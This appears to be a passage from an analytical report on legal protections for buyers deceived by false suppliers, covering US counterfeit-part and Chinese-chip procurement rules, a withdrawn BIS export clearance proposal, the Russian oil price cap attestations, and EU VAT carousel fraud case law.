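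Companies had a different worry about the second row of the table. If a contractor "assumes responsibility" for parts from a supplier it has approved, that could easily mean it pays for the rework. A commenter asked DoD whether the safe harbour would still apply. DoD answered that it covers parts from every category of source, as long as the contractor meets the conditions for that category. On this reading, the contractor is responsible for inspecting and testing the part, but not automatically for the cost if the part turns out to be counterfeit. That is the sensible interpretation, though DoD added that each case would depend on its facts.

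DoD can audit and reject a contractor's choice of approved suppliers. One company wanted DoD to presume that suppliers were approved until DoD decided otherwise. DoD pointed to a rule it had just proposed, and the current clause accordingly lets a contractor go ahead with a purchase unless DoD tells it not to. DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2018) completed this series of rules on sources.

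### How the protection widened

Section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012 at first made the cost of counterfeits and rework unallowable without exception, however careful the contractor had been. In January 2013 Congress added an exception with the three conditions, but the second condition then covered only parts that the government had supplied. DoD included this version in its May 2014 rule.

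Some companies argued that a contractor could qualify for the safe harbour by giving notice and having either an approved system or government-supplied parts. DoD replied that the statute required all three, and that its legislative history showed this was deliberate. Other commenters asked for exemptions for parts that came straight from the manufacturer, for old parts with no trusted supplier left, and for counterfeits made by organised criminals or a foreign intelligence service. DoD refused them all because the statute did not allow them.

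One commenter made a stronger objection, that the new exception took away protection. A standard clause on government property already entitled contractors to an adjustment when the government gave them something unfit for use, whether or not they had an approved system for detecting counterfeits. DoD answered that the property clause was not about allowable costs. That may be correct, but the exchange suggests that the safe harbour was worth little in its first two years, when it covered contractors only for counterfeits the government had supplied, and on stricter terms than the commenter thought they already had.

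Congress extended the second condition in November 2015 to cover parts that contractors had bought under the source rules, and DoD's rule followed on 30 August 2016. From then on, the safe harbour could protect a contractor that a commercial supplier had deceived.

The 2016 rule also clarified when a contractor counts as having found a counterfeit. The statute applied to a contractor that "discovers" one. A commenter feared that if learning of a counterfeit from someone else's GIDEP alert did not count, companies would race to report first, before gathering the facts. DoD changed the wording to "becomes aware" and included GIDEP alerts. It also said that a contractor has not discovered a counterfeit if the government found it and told the contractor. The final text covers becoming aware "by other means", which might be broad enough to include being told by the government, but relying on that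 reading would be risky.

### Who can meet the conditions

The approved detection system is probably the hardest condition to meet. DoD's requirements for one are in the DFARS subpart titled *Contractor Liability for Loss of or Damage to Property of the Government*. The twelve requirements include staff training, inspection and testing, tracing parts, quarantining suspect ones, screening GIDEP reports and controlling obsolete stock. DoD imposes them on contractors subject to the federal Cost Accounting Standards, generally the larger ones, and on their suppliers of electronic parts. If a contractor's system is inadequate, DoD may disapprove its whole purchasing system or withhold payments.

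Contracts set aside for small businesses do not include the clause that requires such a system. This spares small firms work, but it can also leave them outside the safe harbour, because DoD may never have had a reason to review and approve any system they do have. A small firm with a cost-reimbursement contract could therefore fail the first condition even if it bought every chip from the manufacturer and reported a counterfeit the next day.

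In 2016, lawyers writing on Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, welcomed the protection but thought its requirements might be "too tall a hurdle" for smaller contractors. They also complained that DoD had barely explained how to choose an approved supplier, or how hard a contractor must look for a part before trying a riskier source. A commentary in the National Law Review said that contractors now had to "vouch" for suppliers when they could not buy from an original source, and that the rules came close to strict liability. That description is fair for contractors that cannot meet all three conditions, but a little too strong for the rules as a whole after 2016, because contractors that meet the conditions can recover their costs. DoD said it could not estimate how many small firms the 2016 rule would affect.

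### A $50,000 batch and $2 million of rework

Suppose a defence contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract buys a batch of chips for $50,000 and solders them into guidance units. A technician then notices that the surface of one chip looks sanded, and laboratory tests show that the whole batch is counterfeit. Replacing the chips and retesting the units costs $2 million. If all three conditions hold, the contractor can charge the government the full $2.05 million, provided the costs are otherwise reasonable.

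A contractor that bought from an authorised distributor and reported within a week still pays the $2.05 million itself if DoD had never approved its detection system.

Suppose the system has approval, but the contractor bought the chip from a broker because the authorised distributor quoted a 40-week wait. The chip is still in production, so the contractor's approval alone does not make a supplier a permitted source. The contractor might argue that a 40-week wait makes the part unavailable and that the broker falls under "anyone else". This argument could succeed if the contractor told the contracting officer about the purchase at the time, tested the chips and kept the results. If it did none of this, it again pays $2.05 million.

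A contractor can also send the notice late or miss a recipient. The 60 days probably start when the technician first suspects a part, because the rule covers suspect parts as well as confirmed ones. If the laboratory took 50 days and the lawyers counted from its report, a notice on day 75 would be late. A contractor that used the batch on four contracts must write to the contracting officer for each of them. If it forgets one officer, it will probably lose the rework costs on that contract. A commenter asked for a single point of contact, but DoD said this was not feasible.

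The contractor loses as much for giving notice a day late as for buying from a complete stranger. It could sue the supplier, which is how the Senate committee that investigated counterfeits assumed contractors would recover their money. A commenter told DoD that this assumption ignored the realities contractors face. In this case the claim would be for about 41 times what the supplier received, and a front company would have closed by the time the contractor sued.

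The rule gives a contractor with an approved system a strong reason not to buy from a broker to save money. If the authorised distributor would have charged $60,000 for the same chips, the broker saved the contractor $10,000. Without the safe harbour, a counterfeit batch costs the contractor $2.05 million, so the saving is not worth it if the chance of a counterfeit is more than about one in 200. Counterfeits are an even greater risk for a small firm that cannot qualify for the safe harbour, because it would pay for the rework wherever it had bought the chips.

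### The proposed rule on Chinese chips

The second mechanism concerns parts that may work properly. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bans SMIC, CXMT and YMTC chips starting on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council's proposed rule of 17 February 2026 would apply the ban to even the smallest purchases and to most electronic products, but exempt commercial services other than IT and telecommunications.

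The section 5949 ban is narrower than section 889, which covers Huawei and other Chinese telecoms equipment. Section 889 in effect makes contractors remove the equipment from their own operations, even those unrelated to government work. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026) notes that section 5949 contains no such general ban on use. The proposed rule would also exempt equipment that a contractor acquired before the ban begins. If the hosting company bought servers with CXMT memory in November 2027, it could keep using them to serve a US agency, but would still have to report them, because the reporting duty applies even where there is an exception.

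#### Reasonable inquiry and suppliers' certificates

A company bidding for a contract would have to certify that it had made a reasonable inquiry and would not supply banned chips, except those it had disclosed. The inquiry would cover information the company already has, including information from outside sources. If that information is not enough, the company would have to require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiries and certify the results. Those suppliers might have to ask their own suppliers.

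The rule does not require an independent audit or any other formal review. A company that acts in good faith may rely on a supplier's certificate "without the need for further inquiry", unless it discovers discrepancies or has reason to doubt the certificate. It could also rely on a public list, which the Commerce Department is considering, of companies that have certified their own products as free of banned chips. (BIS's list of approved chip designers is different, because it depends on government approval.)

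This is much better for a deceived buyer than the clause on counterfeits. A supplier's lie about who made a memory chip does not by itself remove the buyer's right to rely on the certificate. BIS's guidance on red flags follows a similar principle, but here the principle would be part of the regulation and the contract.

A certificate may be no more reliable than the least careful company in the chain. Suppose a storage drive passes through five companies, each relying on the previous one's certificate, and each introduces an undetected error 2 percent of the time. About one drive in ten would then have a false certificate, even though nobody acted in bad faith. The FAR Council assumes that a main contractor will spend 12 hours a year on its inquiry and certificate, and a supplier four, which suggests that the government does not expect deep investigation. The Council considered requiring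 evidence such as a hardware bill of materials (a list of every component in a product), but decided against it for now because of the cost and because few companies in the industry use such lists.

Other parts of the government trust suppliers less. In July 2026 DoD sought comments on a future ban on certain circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Mondaq's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework For Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a contractor that wanted a waiver could not rely on suppliers' attestations. It would need an international supply-chain certification, manufacturing data that traces a board to the machines that made it, and independent testing before use. DoD's stated reason is that factories in those countries cannot guarantee the protection of sensitive information. That concern is different from false statements of origin,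 so the two approaches may not conflict.

#### Disclosure and the 72 hours

A bidder that knows its products contain banned chips must disclose them with its bid and state who made them, what they do and whether there are alternatives. Disclosure does not automatically disqualify the bidder. The agency can decide that an exception applies, seek a renewable waiver of up to two years, or choose another bidder.

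After the award, a contractor must report within 72 hours if it finds a banned chip that it had not disclosed, hears of one from any source or has reason to suspect one. The FAR Council reads the statute as setting a maximum of 60 days and allowing it to choose a shorter limit. The earlier version it put out for comment in May 2024 gave contractors 60 days, according to Mondaq's *'(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May'* (2024). The Council justifies the change by comparing it with other reporting deadlines, such as 72 hours for cyber incidents, three business days for Kaspersky software and one business day for banned telecoms equipment.

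Three days is short for what the report must contain, although a contractor need only give what it knows at the time. The deadline also runs over weekends, so a contractor that became suspicious at 4 p.m. on a Friday would have until 4 p.m. on Monday, whereas under the Kaspersky rule it would have until Wednesday. Doubt that ends a contractor's right to trust a certificate will usually also start the 72 hours, so a purchasing manager's email saying that a certificate "looks odd" could do both.

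#### The two safe harbours

To qualify for protection, a contractor must make a timely report of the banned chips. If it made or assembled the product itself, it must also make a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to find and remove them. Similar protection applies to disclosures made with a bid.

Suppose a contractor sells storage servers to an agency and relies on a drive maker's certificate that they contain no YMTC chips. On a Friday, a technician opens a drive and finds one. The proposed rule gives the contractor 72 hours to report it, so the safe harbour would cover a report on Monday morning but not one three weeks later, which a 60-day limit would have allowed. If the contractor had assembled the drives itself, it would also need records of its search for the chips and of their removal. If it noticed in March that the certificate named the wrong model and did nothing, its 72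 hours probably ran out that month.

The proposed rule excludes civil liability "on the basis of such notification", which could mean that a contractor that reports is immune from civil liability for having supplied the chips. It could also mean only that the report itself cannot be the ground for a claim, so the government could still sue over a false certificate it learned of in another way. In discussing costs, the Council mentions "potential liability for failing to conduct a reasonable inquiry", which suggests that a company that never made the inquiry it certified should not expect to escape liability by reporting later.

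It is also unclear who pays for new drives. The proposed rule addresses the cost of rework only for certain chip designers that fail to report. It does not define civil liability, so an agency could argue that an ordinary contractual duty to replace unsuitable goods still applies. The defence rule on counterfeits addresses this cost but does not protect against other claims.

#### Objections and present status

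In comments dated 20 April 2026, the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, called the rule "overly broad in its practical application" and warned of new burdens across a wide range of contracts (PSC 2026). Companies had complained about the 2024 version that banned chips can enter a product at almost any stage of manufacture. They also asked the government to protect proprietary information and to let contracting officers decide case by case whether the ban should apply. The FAR Council did not accept the case-by-case approach, but it gave commercial products with no alternative source an extra year, until 23 December 2028.

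The Council puts the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, $530 million of it in the first. It estimates that 5 percent of the companies that must make inquiries, main contractors and suppliers together, may have to disclose banned chips, and puts that at 2,295 companies. That is 5 percent of the 45,900 main contractors alone. With the 229,500 suppliers included, the number would be 13,770. The Council also uses the 2,295 figure for the number of companies that may have to replace products, at an average of $50,000 each, so the first-year cost could be considerably higher if the 5 percent is right.

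The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line on China, supports the ban. It has proposed widening the safe harbour to cover a company that made a reasonable inquiry into its own products and failed to find the banned chips. The Council's version protects such a company only if it later reports the chips and documents its effort to remove them. FDD's version would protect it for the inquiry alone, which might encourage companies to look harder. But a company could also make a cursory inquiry, find nothing and be protected, so much would depend on how strictly officials interpreted "reasonable".

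The government missed the statutory deadline of 23 December 2025 for a final rule, and the proposal was still pending in early December 2026. In June the FAR Council proposed a broader reorganisation of its security rules, with a common standard of reasonable inquiry and a 72-hour deadline for several other bans. The summary in Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework For Security And Supply Chain* (2026) does not list the semiconductor proposal among the earlier rules that the reorganisation would absorb. Still, the reorganisation suggests that the Council wants to keep the 72-hour deadline, so contractors hoping to get the 60 days back will probably be disappointed.

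## Signed attestations and advance clearance

The safe harbours in US procurement mostly help contractors that have already found a bad part. A company about to spend $20 million on servers would rather know its legal position before it pays. The authority can provide that certainty by examining the deal and saying that it has no objection, or the law can let the company rely on a statement signed by the other party. BIS proposed advance clearance in 2004 and dropped it two years later. In 2022 the G7 countries and their allies chose signed attestations for companies that ship, insure or finance Russian oil, and that scheme is still running.

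### The clearance BIS offered in 2004

In a proposal published on 13 October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set three steps for a company that wanted protection. The company had to obtain any licence required for the goods or their destination. It had to check the other parties against government lists, such as the Entity List and the list of people barred from exporting. It also had to look for red flags and resolve them as BIS's guidance described.

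The company then had to send BIS a written report, by post or courier, describing each red flag and how the company had resolved it. It had to wait for an answer, which BIS expected to give within 45 days in most cases. BIS could agree that the company had dealt with the red flags, disagree and say what further information it needed, impose a licence requirement, or ask for more time. If the date in BIS's acknowledgement passed without an answer, the company had to telephone, and could rely on its own assessment only if an official said that no reply was coming. While it was reviewing the report, BIS would send back any licence application for the same deal.

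The protection covered only the red flags that the company had reported, so a company that overlooked a warning sign had no protection on that point. BIS's agreement would not bind the agency or a prosecutor if the company actually knew the truth or was aware that it was more likely than not, or if the report "misstated or withheld" relevant material.

The offer was open to anyone involved in an activity subject to the EAR, not only exporters, and it covered General Prohibition Ten among other rules. The hosting company could therefore have used the procedure before it bought the servers. Its report would have included the reseller's licence number, and BIS could have checked its records and found that it had never issued such a licence. The buyer could not have checked the number itself, because BIS does not publish the licences it grants.

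### A lower threshold in the same package

BIS also proposed changing the definition of knowledge. It would have replaced the present test of "high probability" with "more likely than not", judged by what a reasonable person in the company's position would have concluded, and dropped the words that limit "conscious disregard" to facts the person knows. BIS said the new probability test matched its existing policy and practice, because companies already treated "high probability" and "more likely than not" as equivalent.

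The list of red flags would have grown from 12 to 23. The additions included a delivery address in a free trade zone, a customer that spells its name differently on different shipments, and documents that the exporter suspects are false. BIS would also have deleted its statement that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR.

BIS argued that the safe harbour would soften these effects because a company could find out before a deal whether it was protected. But exporters noticed that much of the risk the safe harbour covered came from the reasonable-person test, which the same proposal would have introduced.

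### What the commenters said

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 18 written comments, nine of them from associations. The most frequent complaint was that the new definition changed the substance of the law. To support this complaint, David Kirby of CustomsPoint, a Texas firm, wrote in a letter included in the bureau's *Record of Comments* that most people without a law degree would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 percent or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 percent.

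The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer (ICOTT), a group of trade associations, made the legal version of this argument in a letter from Eric Hirschhorn, who later ran BIS from 2010 to 2017. He equated high probability with "clear and convincing evidence", the standard that American courts typically apply before they let doctors withhold life-prolonging treatment from a patient who cannot decide, whereas "more likely than not" is the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits. He added that a reasonable-person test would treat carelessness as knowledge, which Congress had avoided when it wrote the anti-bribery law from which BIS copied its definition.

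Boeing said that under General Prohibition Ten, a lower threshold would force mechanics to stop servicing an airliner on weaker suspicions, even if it carried thousands of passengers a month for a legitimate airline. BIS had probably not considered this. Boeing thought even the existing threshold was too low where flight safety was at stake.

The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the US Small Business Administration that represents small firms, also opposed the proposal. BIS had certified that the proposal would have no significant economic effect on a substantial number of small firms. It had counted 149 companies that applied in 2003 for licences that depend on knowledge, and estimated that up to 106 of them were small. The office's *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* rejected the claim that the change was only a clarification, and warned that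 small businesses previously not liable could now face fines and legal bills. The office wanted BIS to analyse the cost properly and publish the analysis for comment before going further.

BIS's count also left out every small exporter that never applies for such a licence. Michael Deal, a Tennessee lawyer who had taught export seminars for years, argued that these firms would suffer most. He quoted one small exporter as saying, "The safest thing to do is just not to export anymore."

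Several associations liked the idea of a safe harbour, and some had asked BIS for one, but they disliked this version. Hirschhorn compared it to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they do not need the money, because an exporter with a serious doubt about a deal could not qualify. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the name "safe harbor" a misnomer. It pointed out that a company would have to do all the work of a licence application and write a report as well, yet would still be exposed if BIS decided that it had been aware that a fact was more likely than not to be true.

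The worst problem was time. ICOTT put the wait for an ordinary licence at 60 to 90 days, so a company that reported first and learned after 45 days that it needed a licence would wait 105 to 135 days in all. Applying for a licence immediately was quicker. A coalition of computer makers that included Dell, IBM and Intel explained that many companies already did this when they were unsure whether they needed one, expecting BIS to return the application and so confirm that they did not. At an advisory committee meeting in March 2005, Maarten Sengers of Black Sengers and Associates remarked that exporters already had a safe harbour, which was to "get a license".

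Commenters suggested many repairs, mostly to the timetable.

| Who | What they proposed instead |
| --- | --- |
| Emergency Committee for American Trade | A first answer within about 10 days, after which the exporter may go ahead |
| National Council on International Trade Development | Notice to BIS, with any objection due within 12 business days |
| ICOTT | An answer within about 20 calendar days, with silence counting as no objection |
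| American Bar Association's international law section | An answer within 30 calendar days, with silence counting as agreement, and licence applications in parallel |
| Sun Microsystems, the AeA technology association and the computer makers' coalition | No report at all for low-level goods, if the exporter has checked the customer against the government's lists |

ICOTT and the bar association's section also wanted BIS to publish the name of any customer it objected to. Otherwise an exporter that asked BIS about a customer would lose the sale to a competitor that had not asked.

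BIS withdrew the whole package on 18 October 2006. Its notice in the Federal Register (2006) recorded the objection that applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster, and the prediction that few firms, if any, would use the safe harbour. BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify the public's duties nor make the regulations more effective. It did not promise a replacement in the notice.

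### Which faults lay in the idea

Most of the problems came from the safe harbour's design. BIS could have set a meaningful deadline, accepted licence applications in parallel and let one report cover repeated sales to the same customer, as the customs lawyers' association asked. It could also have offered the safe harbour under the old definition of knowledge, which the semiconductor association said it would support.

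Commenters paid little attention to a drafting fault that would have hurt deceived buyers in particular. BIS's agreement lapsed if the report misstated relevant material, and the text did not require the misstatement to be deliberate. Suppose the hosting company had, in good faith, copied the university's name from a forged end-user statement into its report, and BIS had agreed that there was no problem. On a literal reading, the company would have lost its protection because of the fraud it was trying to guard against. Adding the word "knowingly" would have fixed this.

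Reviewing a deal carefully enough to grant advance clearance is much the same work as licensing it, and probably takes about as long. The agency also has to rely on what the applicant says, except where it has its own records or intelligence. Clearance is therefore most useful when the agency knows something the applicant cannot find out, such as whether a licence number is real.

BIS designed a clearance procedure suited to large, unusual deals, but the companies that had asked for a safe harbour sold cheap items in bulk and wanted help with small, routine sales. The companies' letters repeatedly mention computer cables, and nobody will wait 45 days for permission to sell a cable. The wait is easier to justify for the hosting company's order. If each of its 512 chips rents for $2 an hour, a 45-day delay costs at most about $1.1 million in lost rent. If clearance reliably exposed false suppliers,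 and a false supplier cost the buyer the full $20 million, the delay would be worth it whenever the chance of fraud was above about one in 18. A reseller with no history and an unexplained discount could easily pose that much risk.

### How the oil price cap works

The price cap on Russian oil deals with transactions too numerous for any official to clear. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia agreed to stop importing Russian oil by sea. They wanted other countries to keep buying it at a lower price, because world prices would have soared if it had left the market. Companies in the coalition provided much of the world's shipping and marine insurance, so the governments used these services as leverage. From December 2022, their companies could ship, insure, finance, broker or flag cargoes of Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, at first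 $60 a barrel. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023.

An insurer may cover a tanker for a year without seeing an invoice for its cargo. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions on a strict liability basis, so the insurer could have broken the law because of a cargo price it had no means of knowing. OFAC (2023) solved this by sorting companies into three tiers according to the price information they normally see.

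| Tier | Who is in it | What they must obtain and keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Oil traders and commodities brokers, who regularly see prices | Invoices, contracts or proof of payment showing a price at or below the cap |
| 2 | Banks, ship's agents and customs brokers, who can sometimes ask for prices | The same documents where practicable, otherwise a signed attestation from the customer |
| 3 | Insurers, shipowners and flag registries, who do not regularly see prices | A signed attestation from the customer |

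The customer attests that the buyer has paid, or will pay, no more than the OFAC price cap. Every company in the chain must keep its records for five years. The process is a safe harbour in the strict sense, since a company that follows it in good faith will not face OFAC penalties even if the price turns out to have been above the cap. Lewis Brisbois' *Updated OFAC Price Cap Guidance Identifies Additional Safe Harbor Requirements* explains that the protection is meant for service providers whose counterparties falsified records or made material misrepresentations.

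Companies that rely on the safe harbour for the Russian oil price cap must still carry out their normal due diligence. OFAC tells all three tiers of companies that a customer's refusal to supply the documents may indicate a purchase above the cap, according to Mondaq's *OFAC releases price cap determination and guidance*. A company may also rely on a certificate that oil is not Russian, but should be careful if it has reason to think the certificate is false.

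Unlike BIS's proposal, attestations require no advance review by an official, so there is no queue and a company can collect as many as it needs. But this also means nobody with independent knowledge checks the statement before the goods ship.

### False attestations and the tightening of December 2023

There is no public count of false attestations because companies keep them in their own files, but indirect evidence points to a lot of evasion. In October 2023 the US Treasury imposed its first sanctions for breaches of the $60-a-barrel price cap on Russian crude, on the owners of two tankers. One tanker had carried crude priced above $80 a barrel and the other above $75, and both had used American service providers. Either those providers had no attestations, or somebody had given them false ones. The Treasury sanctioned the shipowners but not the providers, as one would expect if the safe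 harbour was working as intended.

Tania Babina, Benjamin Hilgenstock and other economists studied Russian customs records from early 2023 and found signs that this happened on more than a couple of ships. Crude leaving Russia's Pacific ports typically sold above the cap, even though Western companies owned or insured many of the tankers that carried it. That is stronger evidence than two cases, but customs prices cannot show who lied to whom.

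A dishonest trader could hide part of the oil price in freight and insurance charges, which fall outside the cap, without forging an invoice. Suppose a refinery pays $75 a barrel, and the invoice shows $60 for oil and $15 for freight and insurance that really cost $6. The attestation matches the invoice, but the seller's side has collected an extra $9 a barrel, or $6.3 million on a cargo of 700,000 barrels. Finkelstein says bad actors had used opaque costs to conceal oil priced above the cap.

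The coalition responded in December 2023, and OFAC gave American companies until 19 February 2024 to adapt. Thompson Hine's *OFAC updates its guidance on the price caps on Russian oil* (2024) identifies two new expectations, an attestation for each loading of Russian oil and itemised records of ancillary costs. Companies that hold the cost details must share them on request with others further down the chain. OFAC also warned that it would regard commercially unreasonable charges for freight or insurance as a sign of evasion.

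The new rule requires an attestation for each loading. Previously, according to JD Supra's *Finding safe harbors*, an insurer could collect one when it renewed an annual policy, or rely on a sanctions clause in the contract. A customer who signed in January might have done so in good faith, but it was making a promise about cargoes it had not yet bought. An attestation for a particular loading covers a particular price, which an investigator can compare with the market price that day. But certain service providers have 30 days after loading to obtain it, by which time the oil may have reached the refinery, so the rule does more to help investigators afterwards than to stop the shipment.

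Stricter paperwork also gave traders a reason to do without Western services, since ships that don't use them need no attestation. The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's large ships against third-party claims, told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its members' cover because of the cap. It considered the cap increasingly unenforceable.

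### The regime in 2026

The attestation system survives, though European governments have come close to abandoning it. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed a blanket ban on maritime services for Russian oil, which would have ended the price cap (Liboreiro, 2026, *Why the EU wants to end the price cap on Russian oil*). At the request of Greece and Malta, which have shipping interests in the trade, member states left the ban out of the sanctions package they adopted in April (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *EU defers proposal to fully ban maritime services for Russian oil*). The package did create a legal basis for a future ban, but imposing one still needs a separate decision (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *EU tightens sanctions with a significant 20th sanctions package*).

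In July the EU froze its price cap on Russian crude at $44.10 a barrel for another year (S&P Global's *EU loosens third-country Russian LNG ban, extends oil price cap in sanctions* (2026)). The United States kept its cap at $60 when the EU and Britain first lowered theirs in 2025, so an attestation that oil was sold at $55 could satisfy an American insurer but not a European one. The White House has also extended a waiver that makes it easier for Russia to sell its oil.

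The EU increasingly relies on lists of ships. By July it had barred more than 670 vessels from its ports and maritime services. On 23 November Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed banning every tanker insured in Russia, as reported in PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026). A port official can check a ship's identity against a list in minutes, whereas finding the true price of its cargo may take an investigation.

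The cap has not kept Russia's income down lately. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) puts Russia's revenue from fossil fuel exports at €754 million a day in October, 14 percent more than in September and the highest since December 2022. This is weak evidence about attestations, since the total also depends on world prices and includes gas, coal, and oil carried on ships that use no Western services. But it suggests that an attestation scheme can keep running and protecting the companies that follow it without achieving much of its wider purpose.

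### From oil cargoes to resold servers

Some of the scheme would work for chips as well as it does for oil. It bases the evidence it asks of each company on what that company normally sees, so a bank financing a server purchase would not have to investigate like a distributor. An attestation for each sale is better than a general promise at the start of a relationship. As with the itemised costs, an attestation is more useful if it gives details that somebody can check, such as serial numbers, previous owners and dates, because a bare statement that a sale is lawful is easy to sign.

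The main difficulty is that the price cap covers oil only for a short time. It applies from the time the oil is sold for shipment until the first sale on land outside Russia, after customs clearance. It applies again if the same crude goes back on a ship, but ends permanently once the crude is refined, because the product no longer counts as Russian. An attestation therefore has to be accurate about the price on only one journey, or a few at most.

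A server remains the same controlled item however many times it is resold, and a violation at any point can taint it. A hosting company that sells its servers after four years can truthfully attest to what it did with them, but it can only repeat what earlier owners told the reseller and the reseller passed on. The final buyer needs to know about all the owners. It may also need a customer to promise not to pass the servers to a prohibited user, but the customer can sign that promise honestly and break it two years later.

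Outsiders can also test an oil attestation more easily than one for a used server, because markets quote crude prices every day and satellites track tankers. No public record shows who owns a used server or where it is. The manufacturer's serial number records come closest, but in the example they exposed the reseller only after a server had failed.

An attestation deters only signatories who expect to still be in business when somebody checks it. An oil trader who lies this month risks being refused insurance next month, yet a large part of the fleet still chose to leave the scheme. A front company that plans to make only one sale doesn't face that risk. The reseller that forged the end-user statement would have signed a false attestation just as readily.

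The hosting company would still own the servers after learning of the lie, and a safe harbour for past conduct would not entitle it to keep using them, even if it gave complete protection against penalties. An oil insurer does not have this problem, because by the time it learns of the lie, the voyage is over and a refinery has probably processed the oil.

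## Who has to prove what: tax and seizure cases

The outcome of disputes over false suppliers often depends on who bears the burden of proof. There are few export control rulings on this, because companies such as AOS and Cadence settled. Courts have considered it far more often in disputes over value added tax (VAT), some of them about computer chips. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has put most of the burden on the tax authorities. Indian courts are divided, and American law on seized goods mostly puts the burden on the owner.

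### How a supplier vanishes with the tax

A business that sells goods to a business in another EU member state charges no VAT but can still reclaim the VAT it paid when it bought them, and fraudsters exploit that refund.

Suppose company A sells processors for €10 million to company B in another member state, where the VAT rate is 20 percent. B sells them to C for €9.8 million plus €1.96 million in VAT, then disappears without paying the tax. B has taken in €11.76 million for goods that cost it €10 million. C sells them to D for €9.9 million plus €1.98 million in VAT and pays the state the €20,000 difference. D sells the processors abroad and reclaims €1.98 million, which leaves the state €1.96 million short. If D's customer is A, the same processors can go through the chain again, which is why tax officials call this carousel fraud.

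C and D may be accomplices or may know nothing. Since B has gone, the authority tries to recover the money from them, usually by refusing D its refund. An honest D is then left with a cost that the VAT system is supposed to pass on to consumers.

### Buyers who could not have known

Optigen, Fulcrum and Bond House were British companies that bought processors in the United Kingdom and sold them to customers in other member states. In 2002 the British tax authority refused Optigen more than £20 million in VAT refunds for two months' trading, and refused Bond House about £13.6 million for one month. A trader in each supply chain had vanished or had used someone else's VAT number. The companies had never dealt with the fraudsters, and Bond House was in good standing with the authority. The nine disputed purchases would have looked to Fulcrum like any of the other 467 it made in the same three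 months.

The British government argued that a chain set up for fraud had no economic substance, so none of the sales in it counted for VAT, including those by innocent traders. Two British tribunals agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *Optigen* (2006). Whether a sale counts for VAT depends on objective facts, such as whether goods changed hands for payment. If it also depended on the secret intentions of other traders, nobody could be certain of their tax position. Whether an earlier seller paid its VAT does not matter either. A buyer therefore keeps its deduction if it did not know about the fraud and had no means of knowing. The magazine *Taxation* (2006) put the resulting refunds at almost £40 million.

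Six months later the same court considered buyers who might have known about the fraud. *Axel Kittel v État belge* (2006) joined two Belgian disputes. In the first, the authorities believed that Computime, a trader in computer components, had knowingly joined a carousel, and they demanded about €18 million in tax and fines. In the second, Recolta had bought 16 luxury cars from a man who kept the VAT, and a Belgian court had found no sign that Recolta suspected this. Under Belgian law a contract with an unlawful purpose is void even if one party is innocent, and the Belgian state argued that a buyer under a void contract has no right to deduct the VAT.

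The Court held that a buyer who "did not and could not know" of the seller's fraud keeps the VAT deduction even if the contract is void. Traders who take every precaution that could reasonably be required of them do not risk losing it. This is close to a safe harbour, though the Court did not list the precautions. But a buyer who knew, or should have known, that the purchase was connected with VAT evasion counts as a participant in the fraud, whether or not it made a profit. The Court reasoned that such a buyer helps the fraudsters, and that refusing the deduction makes fraud harder.

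Calling someone an accomplice because they should have known is harsh, since the word normally implies knowledge. American exporters defeated a similar "reasonable person" standard in 2006, the year the Court adopted this one for VAT. The difference is easier to defend given what is at stake. A buyer who fails the VAT test loses a tax deduction, whereas knowledge under the EAR can also lead to a denial order or prison. Even so, the loss can be out of proportion to the buyer's part in the fraud. VATupdate's *Comments on ECJ C-108/20* (2022) reports that the buyer need not have taken any active part in it. VATupdate's *Comments on ECJ C-596/21* (2022) reports that the fraud may also lie further back, with the original seller. In that case, which concerned a car, the Court added that the buyer could lose the whole deduction even if the fraudster had evaded only part of the tax.

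### What a tax authority may demand

After *Kittel*, some tax authorities treated almost any missing check as proof that the buyer should have known. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed two Hungarian examples in *Mahagében* (2012).

Mahagében bought acacia logs under 16 invoices and resold them. Its supplier had declared the sales and paid the VAT, but inspectors concluded that the supplier had never had enough logs and had no suitable lorry. They refused Mahagében's VAT deduction, partly because it had not checked whether the supplier was a registered business that possessed the logs. The other buyer, Mr Dávid, was a builder whose subcontractor turned out to have no employees and had copied his own father-in-law's invoices. Nobody disputed that the building work had taken place.

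The Court held that an authority may refuse a deduction only if it proves with objective evidence that the buyer knew or should have known the purchase was connected with fraud. The authority cannot generally require buyers to check that a supplier is a taxable business, has the goods and pays its VAT, or to keep documents showing this. Inspecting traders is the state's job, for which it has tax returns and legal powers, and demanding such checks would shift that job to buyers. A reasonable trader may still have to make enquiries when there are signs of fraud, and how far they must go depends on the circumstances.

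The BIS guidance on red flags spares companies much the same checks, but this ruling has more legal force because national courts must apply it even against their own country's tax authority.

The next question was whether a supplier could be so plainly false that the buyer's good faith no longer mattered. In the *Tóth* case (2012), the authorities had struck the supplier off the business register, and the Court held that this alone did not defeat the buyer's claim. *PPUH Stehcemp* (2015) went further. A Polish company had bought diesel in 2004 from Finnet, which was in the commercial register but not registered for VAT. Finnet filed no tax returns, published no accounts and had no licence to sell fuel, and its registered office was too dilapidated for any business. Polish rules treated it as a "non-existent trader" whose invoices gave no right to a deduction.

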